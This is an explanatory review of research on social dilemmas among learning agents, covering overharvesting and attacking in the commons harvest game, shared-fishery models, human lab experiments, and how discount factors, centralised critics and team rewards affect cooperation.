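In the diagram for episode 3,000, an agent earns more by tagging than by not tagging, no matter how many others tag. Tagging is therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium is for all twelve agents to tag. But the group's average income is highest when five agents tag and seven don't. Each of those seven could earn more by tagging, though the group's average income would fall if they all did.

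The diagram also shows that, with more than five non-taggers, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger helps the remaining taggers and hurts the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers face one fewer attacker, while the non-taggers have one more competitor for the apples they can reach. In the diagram for episode 500, the same change lowers everyone's return. The incentives changed because the policies had changed between these two points in training.

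This is good evidence that tagging served the agents' own interests, subject to the same limits as the payoff matrix for Gathering. It doesn't show whether overharvesting did, because both kinds of policy came from selfish training and were compared on their use of the beam, not on how carefully they harvested. Testing Perolat and colleagues' claim that taking more is typically dominant would require a diagram comparing greedy harvesters with careful ones.

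*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports measured payoffs for two agents in a version of the game. Its defectors both stun their rival and harvest without restraint. Two defectors each earned about 0.06 per step. A lone defector earned about 0.9, while its victim earned about −0.01, because every step carried a small penalty and the victim was stunned most of the time. An agent facing a defector therefore does slightly better by defecting than by cooperating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But because these policies combine attack with overharvesting, the payoffs don't show how much of the gain comes from each. An agent could hardly average 0.9 apples per step on a bare map, so most of the lone defector's gain probably came from having the apples to itself.

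### A shared fishery and a meaningless signal

If agents overharvest because their interests conflict, giving them useless information shouldn't help. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) tested this prediction in a simulated fishery with up to 64 independent learners, trained with PPO and a discount factor of 0.99.

At each step, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. It sees only its own previous effort and reward, and knows neither how many fish are left nor what the others are doing. If s is the current stock, S the level at which an unfished stock settles, and E the total effort, then the catch is

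H = sE/(2S), or the whole stock if that is less,

and each agent's share of it is proportional to its effort. The fish that remain, x = s − H, grow into the next step's stock:

s′ = x e^(1 − x/S)

Fishing costs nothing, so an agent that cares only about the current step should always fish at full effort. A patient agent's best choice depends on what the others do. In one setting that Danassis and colleagues describe, with four agents and S at about 1.58, a small stock multiplies by about e, or 2.7, in each step. It can therefore survive only if the agents leave at least 1/e of it, or about 37 per cent, which requires keeping their total effort below 2. If all four fish at full effort, they take everything in one step.

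The agents could fish sustainably without any signal if each put in an effort of about 0.4 at every step. The equations imply that if the other three stay at 0.4, an agent that settles at 0.5 earns about 4 per cent more per step in the long run than it would at 0.4. At 0.6 it earns about 8 per cent less, because the stock shrinks, and at full effort it drives the stock towards zero. A patient, selfish agent among careful fishers should therefore be fairly careful too. If the other three fish at full effort, however, restraint can't save the stock, and the agent does best by taking what it can.

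In this setting, the fishery is more like Stag Hunt than the prisoner's dilemma. Careful fishing is close to an equilibrium even without threats or concern for others. Depletion is also an equilibrium, so agents that deplete the fishery have failed to coordinate.

The signal that Danassis and colleagues added was a number, visible to all agents, that cycled through a fixed sequence, usually with as many values as there were agents. It contained no information about the fish. With the signal, the range of conditions in which agents avoided depletion was 46 per cent wider on average. Their combined income rose by an average of 258 per cent, though cases where the agents without a signal had quickly run out of fish raised this average considerably. When fish were abundant, the income gain fell below 10 per cent.

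The agents used the signal to take turns. In the four-agent setting, two agents fished on the first and third numbers, and the other two on the second and fourth. In a case with two agents and three numbers, each agent fished on one number and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

This is fairly strong evidence that poor coordination caused some of the depletion, because the signal did not change the agents' rewards, the growth of the fish or the learning rule. It is less clear how the signal helped. It allowed the agents to learn joint policies, such as taking turns, that were unavailable without it. It may also have made learning easier, since an agent's reward depends on fewer others when most are resting.

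The learning method also mattered. Danassis and colleagues tried DDPG, another method for continuous actions, and it failed to find sustainable policies with or without the signal. They suspect that PPO did better because it avoids large policy changes, which can be catastrophic when a single bad step wipes out the fish stock.

None of this shows that agents in the commons game would stop overharvesting if they had a signal. They can see part of the map and attack each other. They can also usually reach an apple and eat it with little harm to themselves, whereas in the fishery, taking too much quickly hurts everyone.

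Language models have similarly drained a shared energy reserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of one model in charge of households drawing on the reserve, and told each to maintain its own supply. The models preserved the reserve while demand stayed within what it could replace, but drained it when demand was higher. The researchers calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained it. These models did not learn by trial and error in the game, so their mistakes may differ from a Q-learner's. But the calculation is another case where patient self-interest doesn't require users to exhaust a common resource.

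It may be different in a commons where restraint mostly benefits others. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language-model agents playing a harvest game wrote notes for themselves after each trial. One note reads "Apples held back mostly go to others", which is the standard argument for overharvesting.

### How people manage a similar commons

Perolat and colleagues modelled their game on laboratory experiments with people. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen et al. (2010) had groups of five collect tokens on a computer screen. The tokens were worth 2 cents each and grew back faster where more remained. Each group started with 210 tokens and could collect about 665 in a four-minute period if it harvested carefully.

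Groups of people who could neither communicate nor punish each other used up the tokens within about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods than in the first. The trained agents also overharvested more as they became better at collecting apples. People can think ahead and don't need thousands of random actions to learn the game, so overharvesting evidently doesn't require the particular weaknesses of Q-learning.

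When participants could send each other messages before a period, groups collected about 92 more tokens per period than the baseline of about 298. They often agreed to wait for a set time so that the tokens could grow back. The benefit lasted into later periods when they could no longer communicate. In an earlier experiment, reported in *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), people who talked face to face agreed to harvest more slowly and divide up the space, whereas the armed agent in the commons game created a territory by force.

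Punishing people had a different effect from tagging agents. Participants could pay one token to take two from someone else, but this did not increase the harvest unless they could also communicate. Janssen et al. suggest that without an explanation, people couldn't tell what they were being punished for. Also, a fined participant can keep harvesting while a tagged agent can't, so tagging protects the apples even if the tagged agent learns nothing from it.

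These experiments are hard to use as a standard for selfish agents, because people care about more than tokens. *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources* (Janssen) attributes human success in managing shared resources partly to trust, concern for others, social norms and a willingness to cooperate with those who cooperate. Someone who keeps an agreement out of loyalty is not showing what a selfish agent would do in the same position.

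Communication makes the comparison harder still. Janssen et al. mention that it may help people understand the resource, predict what others will do and coordinate their plans, which would all help even a purely selfish player. But it may also create peer pressure or a sense of belonging, which would affect only people who care what others think. The agents in the commons game have no such concerns and no way to make an agreement, so people's ability to avoid overharvesting by talking doesn't show that the agents missed an option they had.

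## Changing the horizon: patience, attack and overharvest

In Gathering, making agents more patient increased defection, because the benefit of an attack comes only later. If agents defected because they cared too little about the future, more patience should have reduced defection. When an agent overharvests, by contrast, it gets its apple at once and the loss comes later. A patient agent should therefore be more willing to leave an apple, provided it expects to benefit from what grows back.

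### Discount factor, episode length and delay

As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond that point still count. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 100 steps carry about 37 per cent of the total weight.

Whether an agent counts as patient depends on how long its actions take to bring rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away keeps 81 per cent of its value, but one 20 steps away keeps only 12 per cent.

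An episode of the commons game lasts 1,000 steps, ten times the horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99, so doubling the episode's length would hardly change the agent's objective at the start. It would change the total harvest that researchers report, which counts every apple equally. During the collapse that Perolat and colleagues describe, the apples ran out after about 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than 1 per cent of its full weight, so losing the harvest from the second half of the episode barely reduces the agents' objective as measured from the first step. The loss carries more weight as it gets closer, but by then there may be few apples left.

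Episode length matters most to agents that know when the end is coming. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* describes simulations of people who harvest a shared resource and give future returns less weight as time runs out. When the simulated people gave the future more weight, overharvesting slowed or reversed. Cooperation still eroded towards the end of every simulation, and the resource eventually collapsed. The agents in the commons game can't tell how much time is left, so they can't plan for the end in this way.

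### What the last apple is worth

A simplified calculation, which does not come from Perolat and colleagues, can separate impatience from the conflict between agents. Suppose one apple is left in a patch, with 12 empty sites within two squares of it. While the apple remains, each empty site has a 0.01 chance of growing an apple at each step. If an agent eats the apple, nothing regrows. The calculation counts only the first apple to grow at each site.

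The chance that a given site first regrows after exactly t steps is 0.01 × 0.99^(t − 1). Discounting each possible date and adding them up gives the present value of one site:

0.01γ + 0.01 × 0.99γ² + 0.01 × 0.99²γ³ + … = 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ)

This is 0.083 apples at γ = 0.9 and 0.497 at γ = 0.99. The agent compares its share of the value of all 12 sites with the one apple it could eat now.

| Who shares the regrowth | γ | Value of sparing the apple | Better choice |
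|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.9 | 0.99 | Almost indifferent |
| One agent | 0.99 | 5.97 | Spare it |
| Twelve agents, equally | 0.99 | 0.50 | Eat it |

A lone agent with γ = 0.9 has little reason to spare the apple, but a more patient lone agent has a strong reason to. For one agent among twelve, greater patience isn't enough, because the agent's share of the regrowth approaches one apple as γ approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

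The result for twelve agents is less certain than for a lone agent, because the calculation leaves out several benefits of sparing the apple. Sites can regrow more than once, regrowth speeds up as apples accumulate, and the agent may still eat the original apple later. Counting repeated regrowth at the same slow rate raises the value of sparing the apple from 0.50 to 0.99 for one agent among twelve, which makes it almost indifferent at the default γ. A slightly more patient agent would then spare the apple. Faster regrowth would strengthen its reason to do so, while the time spent walking to the new apples would weaken it.

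The calculation also assumes that the other agents leave the apple alone. Suppose instead that at each step there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else eats it. The apple then has to survive t such risks to produce regrowth t steps from now, so γ becomes 0.9γ in the formula. Even if the agent didn't discount the future (γ = 1) and could keep everything that regrew, sparing the apple would be worth only 0.99. This perfectly patient agent would therefore behave like the lone agent with γ = 0.9. A researcher who sees an agent eat the last apple can't tell from that alone whether it was impatient or expected others to eat the apple.

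### Patient harvesters in a shared fishery

Economists studied how patience affects a shared resource well before these experiments. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two parties that fish the same stock, each taking account of the other's catch. Each party maximises its own discounted utility over time. Its utility at each step is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one.

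If the harvesters leave a stock y, measured as a fraction of its unfished level, it grows to y^g by the next step, where g is between 0 and 1. The product of the growth exponent g and the discount factor γ is m = gγ. The model extends to n identical harvesters.

If every harvester takes a fixed share of the stock, a stock that is 1 per cent larger now raises a harvester's catch by 1 per cent now, by g per cent at the next step, by g² per cent at the one after, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m). A harvester that catches c gains 1/c in utility from one more unit of fish, while leaving that unit in the water is worth m/(1 − m) × 1/y to it. It fishes until the two are equal, which gives

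c = y(1 − m)/m

When all n harvesters do this, the share of the stock they leave is

m/(n − (n − 1)m)

If m = 0.9, a single owner leaves 90 per cent of the stock, two harvesters leave 82 per cent and seven leave 56 per cent. Leaving 90 per cent is also best for a group of any size, so any shortfall is overharvesting. The table shows how the shares change with patience when g is 10/11, so that γ = 0.99 gives m = 0.9.

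| γ | One harvester leaves | Two leave | Seven leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 69% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 56% |
| Approaching 1 | 91% | 83% | 59% |

Patience reduces overharvesting but doesn't end it. Each harvester still ignores the harm its catch does to the others, however heavily it weights its own future rewards. The damage also accumulates from one step to the next. At γ = 0.99, a single owner's stock settles at about 35 per cent of its unfished level, but with seven harvesters it settles at about 0.3 per cent. The seven together catch only about 4 per cent as much per step as the single owner would.

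In this equilibrium, harvesters respond only to the current stock, as the agents in the commons game respond only to what they currently see. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the harvesters respond to past catches as well, and gave conditions under which this leads to an outcome that no harvester could improve on without hurting another. A threat to return to overharvesting can be very effective in this model. With two harvesters, γ = 0.99 and g = 10/11, a harvester that breaks an agreement to fish at the best rate for the group gains about 0.18 units of utility at first. The permanent return to overharvesting then lowers its utility by about 26 units. So patient agents overharvest in this model partly because they cannot respond to each other's past behaviour.

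Harvesters in the fishery would never let the stock disappear, because their utility is logarithmic and catching nothing is infinitely bad. In the commons game, an apple is always worth 1 to an agent, so collecting none is not infinitely bad, and a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends.

### When the threat of collapse is enough

Patience has a stronger effect when defection risks a severe loss for everyone. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a group whose members decide whether to contribute to a public good while their environment is at risk of collapse. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, caring more about the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem, or even into what they call a comedy of the commons, where each actor does best to cooperate whatever the others do. In other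 conditions, even strong concern for the future does not have this effect.

The number of actors matters too. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), a summary from the institute of one of the researchers, explains that larger groups must face a more severe collapse before their members will cooperate. Barfuss and colleagues find that in large groups the critical severity settles at a fixed amount per actor, so a group twice as large must face a collapse about twice as bad. As with the last apple, the likely reason is that one member of a large group has little effect on whether the collapse happens, so it needs a lot to lose before contributing is worthwhile.

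Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived similar conditions for Q-learners and actor-critic learners. In one of their games, two agents see only whether the environment is productive or degraded. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other a benefit, b_A in the productive state and a smaller b_B in the degraded one. If either agent defects, the environment is degraded at the next step, and mutual cooperation restores it. Geng and colleagues find that cooperation in both states is stable when

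γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

The condition compares what a defector saves now with what it loses at the next step. If c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1, cooperation is stable when γ is above 0.5. If degradation lowers the benefit only to 2.5, γ would have to be above 2, so no amount of patience is enough. In simulations, agents that started from constant defection consistently learned to cooperate in both states. They did so without retaliating, because defection degraded the environment and lowered later benefits.

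In the version for groups, k agents contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies their contributions by r_A in the prosperous state or by r_B in the degraded state, then divides the result equally. The chance that a prosperous environment degrades equals the fraction of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

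and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.5, groups of four can sustain cooperation when γ is above about 0.67. Groups of five can't sustain it at any γ, because the right-hand side never exceeds 4.5. For a commons with twelve agents, this suggests that reducing the number of agents who share each patch could do more than making all of them more patient.

### Experiments that vary the discount factor

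Recent simulations of learners in simpler games mostly show more cooperation at higher γ. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners played their neighbours on a grid, and cooperation almost vanished when γ was 0.7 or lower, however many neighbours each agent had. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where Q-learners had reputations, raising γ at a fixed learning rate also increased cooperation markedly.

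*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) finds the most cooperation at an intermediate γ, so more patience does not always increase cooperation. Agents were more likely to keep cooperating at 0.9 than at 0.6, but at 1.0 they were more likely to switch to defection and stay there. In this model, an agent's learning signal depends partly on its reputation, and a very high γ weakens reputation's influence. The decline may therefore be specific to models that combine rewards and reputation this way.

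Geng and colleagues found another case where patience can undermine cooperation. In their repeated game, grim trigger became unstable at high γ when exploration was rare, while win-stay, lose-shift remained stable and agents learned it reliably. This is likely because patient agents lose too much from permanent retaliation. After an accident starts mutual defection, a patient agent may gain by repeatedly trying to cooperate until the other happens to cooperate at the same time. Agents that do this are no longer playing grim trigger, so the threat that supported cooperation is gone.

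Language models allow a different kind of test, because an experimenter can change the discount factor in their game without retraining them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents that could gossip about each other played a donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models, especially those designed for reasoning, cooperated more at the higher values. The discount factor can't have caused this by affecting trial-and-error learning, since it played no part in the models' training. But their training data may have included a good deal of game theory, so the result shows more about how they reason than about what selfish learners discover for themselves.

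None of these experiments tests whether patience prevents overharvesting on a map of apples. In most of them, agents choose directly between cooperating and defecting, and a defector's partners can respond within a round or two. In the commons game, a Q-learner has to connect eating an apple with other apples failing to grow perhaps 100 steps later.

### Why a higher γ also changes the learning

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes planning, which is computing a solution to a game whose rules are known, from learning, which is approximating one from experience. Changing γ affects both. It can move a game across a threshold such as those Geng and colleagues derived, so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but it also makes the value of each action harder to learn.

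One reason is that a longer horizon brings more chance events into the return. If the reward at each step varies independently with variance σ², the discounted return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9 and 50σ² at γ = 0.99. The more patient agent therefore needs nearly ten times as many sampled returns to detect a given difference between two actions. When the actions' effects are immediate, the longer horizon adds only noise. When the benefits are delayed, it also increases the difference between the actions, which partly offsets the noise. In the last-apple calculation, a lone agent gains almost nothing by sparing the apple at γ = 0.9 but about five apples at γ = 0.99.

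Q-learning can also be slower and less accurate when γ is high, because it updates each estimate using the estimate for the next situation, multiplied by γ. Even if an agent could update all its estimates at once without sampling noise, each round of updates would shrink the initial errors only by a factor of γ. Reducing them to 1 per cent of their original size would take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. If each update also introduces a small constant error, the final error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which is 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99.

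A longer horizon also makes an agent's estimates depend more on what the other agents will do. With γ = 0.99, the value of leaving an apple depends on how the others behave over the next 100 steps or so, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Raising γ to make agents less short-sighted can therefore make non-stationarity worse.

Agents that see only part of their environment may have particular trouble with a high γ. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied learners that treat what they observe as the true state of the world. To reach good outcomes, these learners often needed to explore more and weight future rewards less than learners that could observe everything. The agents in both apple games see only part of the map, so they may have a similar problem.

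In Barfuss and Mann's model, γ also affects exploration. Their agents choose actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between estimated values, and they multiply rewards by 1 − γ to keep those values on the same scale as the rewards. One extra apple therefore adds 0.1 to an action's value at γ = 0.9 but only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With a choice intensity of 10, an agent picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9 and 52 per cent at γ = 0.99. The more patient agent acts more randomly even though the choice intensity is the same. The ε-greedy agents in the apple games avoid this effect because they choose the action with the highest estimate, however small its lead.

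An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by changing the delay instead of γ. In the last-apple calculation, raising the chance of regrowth from 0.01 to 0.1 makes sparing the apple worth 5.7 to a lone agent with γ = 0.9, close to the 5.97 for γ = 0.99 with the original regrowth chance. If agents learned restraint with the shorter delay but not with the higher γ, the difficulty would probably be learning over a long horizon. But faster regrowth also lets a patch support more harvesters, so a fair comparison for a group would have to adjust for that.

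One could also train several new agents at different values of γ against the same frozen co-players, then score each by its discounted return at γ = 0.99. The agent trained at 0.99 should do at least as well as the others, because it was trained to maximize that return. If an agent trained at 0.9 scored higher, the more patient agent would have failed to learn what was in its own interest.

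## Changing the reward or the training: team rewards and centralised critics

Raising γ changes both what an agent tries to maximise and how hard that is to learn. Centralised training, in which agents share information or rewards while they learn, can also change both. Researchers use the term for three different methods, only one of which leaves the agents' incentives unchanged.

An experimenter can replace all the agents with one controller that sees everything, chooses every action and maximises the combined reward. The experimenter can also keep the agents separate but give them a team reward, so that each agent receives the same share of everyone's apples. Or each agent can keep its own reward and learn with a centralised critic, which estimates value from all agents' observations and actions during training and is not used afterwards.

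| Change | Reward each learner maximises | Information used in training | Information used to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Combined | Everything | Everything |
| Team reward | Combined | Own observations | Own observations |
| Centralised critic, individual rewards | Own | Everyone's observations and actions | Own observations |

A single controller for all the agents removes the conflict of interest, the other learners and the partial views at once. If overharvesting stops, the experimenter can't tell which change mattered. If it continues, the task may have been too hard for the controller. With eight actions per agent, a controller has 64 joint actions for two agents and about 69 billion for twelve. Yasir and colleagues' single controller mostly failed to catch a randomly moving stag, even with only two agents to move.

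The centralised critic is the most useful of the three for this dispute because it improves the learning signal without changing the selfish reward. If agents stopped defecting when trained with one, their earlier defection probably came from poor learning.

### How a centralised critic works

In an actor-critic learner, the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of future reward. An independent learner's critic uses only the agent's own observations. Suppose such an agent spares an apple, and a neighbour out of view strips the patch. The critic lowers its estimate for sparing apples, but it can't separate the effect of the agent's choice from the effect of the neighbour's. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of noise gets worse in larger groups. In a simple coordination game with two actions,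 each additional agent halves the chance that a single sample will push a learner in the right direction.

Their method, MADDPG, gives every agent its own centralised critic. Another team developed a similar method, COMA, at the same time, but with one critic for a group that shares its reward. MADDPG works as follows:

1. The agents play, each choosing an action from its own observation. A replay buffer stores everyone's observations (x), actions (a₁ to aₙ) and individual rewards, along with the next observations (x′).
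2. For a stored step, the method works out what each agent would do next (a′₁ to a′ₙ), using slightly delayed copies of the agents' current policies.
3. Agent i's critic moves its estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), where rᵢ is agent i's own reward.
4. Agent i's actor holds the other agents' recorded actions fixed and shifts its policy towards actions that would raise Qᵢ.
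5. After training, the agents act without their critics.

The other agents' rewards do not appear in agent i's update, so it is as selfish as before.

Lowe and colleagues argue that this deals with non-stationarity, because once the critic knows everyone's actions, the probability of each next state no longer depends on anyone's policy. This is true of a single step, but the return over many steps still depends on what the others do later, so the critic's estimates have to change as their policies change. Step 2 therefore needs the other agents' policies as well as their recorded actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that this requirement comes from MADDPG's particular critic, not from centralised critics in general. Where the true policies are unavailable, agents can learn approximate models of each other, which worked as well as the true policies in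 one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks.

In that task, a speaker could see which of three landmarks was the target, and a listener had to go there. Both were rewarded for getting the listener there. With several standard independent learning methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and stop in the middle of the landmarks. With centralised critics, it reached the target 84 per cent of the time.

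The two agents had the same interests, so selfishness can't explain why the independent learners failed. Independent learners in a social dilemma may have similar trouble, but Lowe and colleagues didn't test any social dilemmas. Their tasks involved teams with a common aim, opposing sides or both, so their results don't show whether a better critic would make selfish agents cooperate.

### A better estimate of the same incentive

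There is a theoretical reason to doubt that it would. In one round of Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with a partner that cooperates half the time, an ordinary critic learns that cooperating earns −2 on average and defecting earns −1. A centralised critic also takes the partner's move into account. It learns that cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0 when the partner cooperates, and that they earn −3 and −2 when the partner defects. Defecting is better by 1 whichever move the partner makes, so the more detailed estimate still favours defection.

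Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If both kinds of critic have accurate values based on what the agents have observed, they change a policy in the same direction on average. A centralised critic therefore can't solve the cooperation problems of independent learners by itself. The proof covers games in which all agents share one reward, but the reasoning seems to apply to individual rewards too, because averaging an agent's centralised estimate over everything the others might see and do gives its ordinary estimate, whether the reward is shared or individual.

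A centralised critic can even make learning noisier. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the analysis, proves that the policy gradient has at least as much variance with a centralised critic as with an ordinary one, once both are accurate. In the example above, the ordinary critic always values cooperation at −2, while the centralised critic values it at −1 or −3, depending on the partner's move.

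This seems to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who wanted a centralised critic partly because independent learning is noisy. But the proofs assume that the agents' policies have stopped changing. While they are still changing, an ordinary critic's averages are out of date, and a centralised critic may be easier to train. In practice the two effects may roughly cancel out. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference on most of the benchmarks they tried. They also warn that when agents see only part of their surroundings, as in both apple games, a critic that sees the true state of the game but not what each agent has observed can mislead the policy.

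Nor does a centralised critic give an agent a memory or make it account for its influence on what the others learn.

### Selfish agents with centralised critics

Training selfish agents twice in the same game, once with ordinary critics and once with centralised ones, would settle the matter if nothing else changed. One suitable game is Commons Harvest, a later version of Perolat and colleagues' commons game. A limited literature search found no such experiment for Commons Harvest, Gathering or Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if agents spend time clearing pollution from a river.

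In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) used PPO to train agents with memory, and gave their critics information hidden from the policies. The selfish agents defected constantly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although each round had a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, and they did poorly as a group in versions of the harvest game and Clean Up. This comes fairly close to a test of centralised critics, but the hidden information covered only how much the agents shared their rewards and what each knew about this. Selfish agents never share rewards, so this information was of no use to their critics, and the result is closer to another test of ordinary independent learning.

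In Baker's main method, agents shared rewards to a random degree in each training episode, and each agent had its own noisy information about who was sharing with whom. Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other but defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. When both agents received the same noisy information, they ended up always defecting. Agents therefore needed a reason to work out from each other's behaviour whether they faced a friend, and working this out seems to have taught them reciprocity.

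Baker also studied attack, in a game with three agents and enough food for two. Agents earned 1 for each step they survived and lost 100 when they died, and they could injure each other. Selfish agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. After training with random sharing, two agents often kept the third away from the food, but not reliably. When Baker fixed the teams in advance, the pair consistently controlled the food and earned more. Baker concludes that the agents' difficulty in forming teams was a learning problem and not a feature of the game. The result does seem to show that the agents are able to work as a team. But fixing the teams also removes the incentive to switch sides, so it doesn't show that a selfish agent would stay with its partner.

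*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine social dilemma games and tests multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which has a centralised critic. Its published settings for MAPPO in Clean Up also use a team reward, so any improvement over selfish agents could come from the critic or the reward. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) has the same problem, because it combines a centralised critic with an extra reward for cooperating.

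Guo and colleagues' results also give some evidence of what a centralised critic adds when agents already have a team reward. MAPPO did well in Clean Up, but it was less stable than independent PPO with a team reward and did worse in two other games. Guo and colleagues suggest that the centralised critic had too much information to process. The comparison is imperfect because, in Clean Up, the MAPPO runs used twice the learning rate and 4 parallel copies of the game instead of 256. Still, the results are consistent with *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), which reports that MAPPO and independent PPO usually perform similarly on standard benchmarks.

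The missing experiment should be easy to run, because Guo and colleagues' MAPPO settings include a switch for individual rewards, but the choice of critic needs care. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) notes that a single critic is often enough when agents share a reward, but that agents with different rewards may each need their own. Some versions of MAPPO use one critic for all agents. If seven agents with individual rewards shared a critic that did not distinguish between their returns, their behaviour might change because their incentives had been mixed together, not because they had learned better.

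### What happens under a team reward

There is much more evidence on team rewards. Guo and colleagues trained independent PPO agents with rewards ranging from fully individual to fully common. The column headings below give the weight of another agent's reward relative to the agent's own, and the entries are average returns.

| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (team reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
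| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |

In both harvest games, agents with a team reward earned about five or six times as much as selfish agents. The team-reward agents learned independently, with exploration noise, partial views and changing co-players, so agents can learn restraint despite these conditions.

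Even so, better learning wouldn't necessarily lead selfish agents to choose restraint. In the earlier calculation for the last apple in a patch, sparing it was worth about six apples to the group but only half an apple to one agent among twelve. After giving up the one it could have eaten, an agent with a team reward gains about five apples by sparing it, while a selfish agent loses half an apple. The team reward makes sparing the apple the better choice, and it also makes the difference between the choices larger and easier to detect.

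Team rewards also make learning harder by obscuring the effect of each agent's actions. If seven agents' returns vary independently and by similar amounts, their total has about seven times the variance of one agent's return. An agent then needs about seven times as many games to detect the effect of its own actions on the total. It may never learn to contribute, because it receives the same reward while its teammates do the work. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

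It probably explains why agents in Clean Up did better with partly shared rewards than with a full team reward. Cleaning the river helps everyone, so a selfish agent has little reason to do it. A full team reward gives each agent a reason to clean, but makes it hard to learn how much its own cleaning helped. COMA, an early attempt to deal with this, uses a centralised critic to estimate how much each agent contributed to the shared reward.

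Guo and colleagues also gave agents a target for how their earnings should compare with those of others. On the open harvest map, agents that aimed for equal earnings had a return of about 68, no better than selfish agents. This makes sense, because agents that strip the map at the same speed have equal earnings. Agents did much better, with a return of about 255, when the target strongly favoured the others.

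### How much reward agents need to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how far agents' interests must overlap before the agents stop overharvesting. They trained PPO agents with memory, each with its own network. To reduce the chance that poor learning would distort the result, they used a curriculum that started with one agent and added others one at a time. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the full curriculum with five random seeds.

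In Commons Harvest, a lone agent collected the most apples. Groups of two, three and four preserved the resource on all five seeds. With five, six or seven agents, the harvest collapsed. Agents that started taking more earned more at first, but once they all did, every agent was worse off.

The 2017 comparison between a lone harvester and a group of twelve changed the map as well as the number of agents. Here, the agents had already learned to harvest with restraint in the same game but stopped as the group grew, which is what the argument from self-interest predicts. Adding an agent also makes the environment less stable and credit harder to assign, but the agents' early gains from taking more suggest that incentives played a large part.

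Willis and colleagues then had the seven agents share their rewards. Each agent keeps a share s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. If agent i earns Rᵢ, its reward after sharing is

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at s = 1/n they have a team reward. At s = 0.29 in a group of seven, an agent keeps 0.29 of the reward for each apple it eats and receives about 0.12 of the reward for each apple another agent eats, so it values its own apples about two and a half times as much as anyone else's.

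The self-interest level is the largest share agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. To estimate it, Willis and colleagues took agents that had learned to be selfish and lowered s in steps to find the largest value at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they measured. Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder because they have to abandon habits that suited them before. The table gives the mean total reward for values of s around the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets.

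| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | Not given |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | Not given | 4,313 (504) |

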